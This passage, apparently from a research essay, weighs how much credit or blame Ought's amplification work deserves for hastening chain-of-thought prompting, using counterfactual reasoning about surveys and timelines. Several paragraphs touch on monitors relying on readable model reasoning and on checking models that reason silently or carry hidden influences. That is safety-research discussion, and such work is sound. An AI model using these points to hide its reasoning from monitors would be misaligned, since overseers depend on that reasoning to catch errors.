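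A survey of prompting methods can create the same impression on a larger scale. Surveys usually group methods by what they do, so a section on decomposition may well put amplification just before least-to-most prompting. Readers will tend to take this order as a line of descent, and later surveys may copy it. But the grouping rests on resemblance and dates, which are the weakest kinds of evidence for influence. Merge sort also resembles these methods and predates them, so the same evidence would make it an ancestor too. Survey writers generally know no more than other readers about where a team got its idea. A survey would be stronger evidence if it included new information, such as an interview with Wei or Zhou, or an early draft that mentioned amplification.

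### One number for both

Credit and blame both depend on how much later chain of thought would have appeared without Ought. Somebody who blames Ought for speeding up AI has to believe the delay would have been noticeable, and then Ought also deserves credit for the readable reasoning that monitors now rely on, because it came from the same method. If the method was inevitable, Ought deserves neither the credit nor the blame.

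The credit and blame may not cancel out, because a month of extra speed and a month of extra monitoring may differ greatly in value, and people who agree on the history can disagree about those values. But if the expected contribution is between 18 hours and two weeks, neither the credit nor the blame is large.

Work that only safety researchers wanted to do is different, because others might have taken much longer to make the same discovery. Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed in July 2023 that using separate contexts reduces hidden influences on a model's answers. No replication on a current reasoning model is widely known, so the gap may already be more than three years. For this work, $g$ is large and $d$ is small, since hardly anyone builds systems this way. If separate contexts turn out to be useful for checking models that reason silently, $d$ will rise, and the research will deserve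 much more credit for this than for anything to do with chain of thought.

The blame would also have been greater if Ought had succeeded. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a concern about plans to speed up the abilities that safety research needs most, such as careful conceptual reasoning and reliable work on tasks with no right answer to check against. A lack of these abilities also holds back AI research in general, so improving them would probably speed up the whole field. Christiano and Ought were trying to use decomposition to get reliable work without an outside check. If factored cognition had worked as well as they hoped, it would have been one of the most useful capabilities anyone could build, and companies would have had strong reasons to adopt it.
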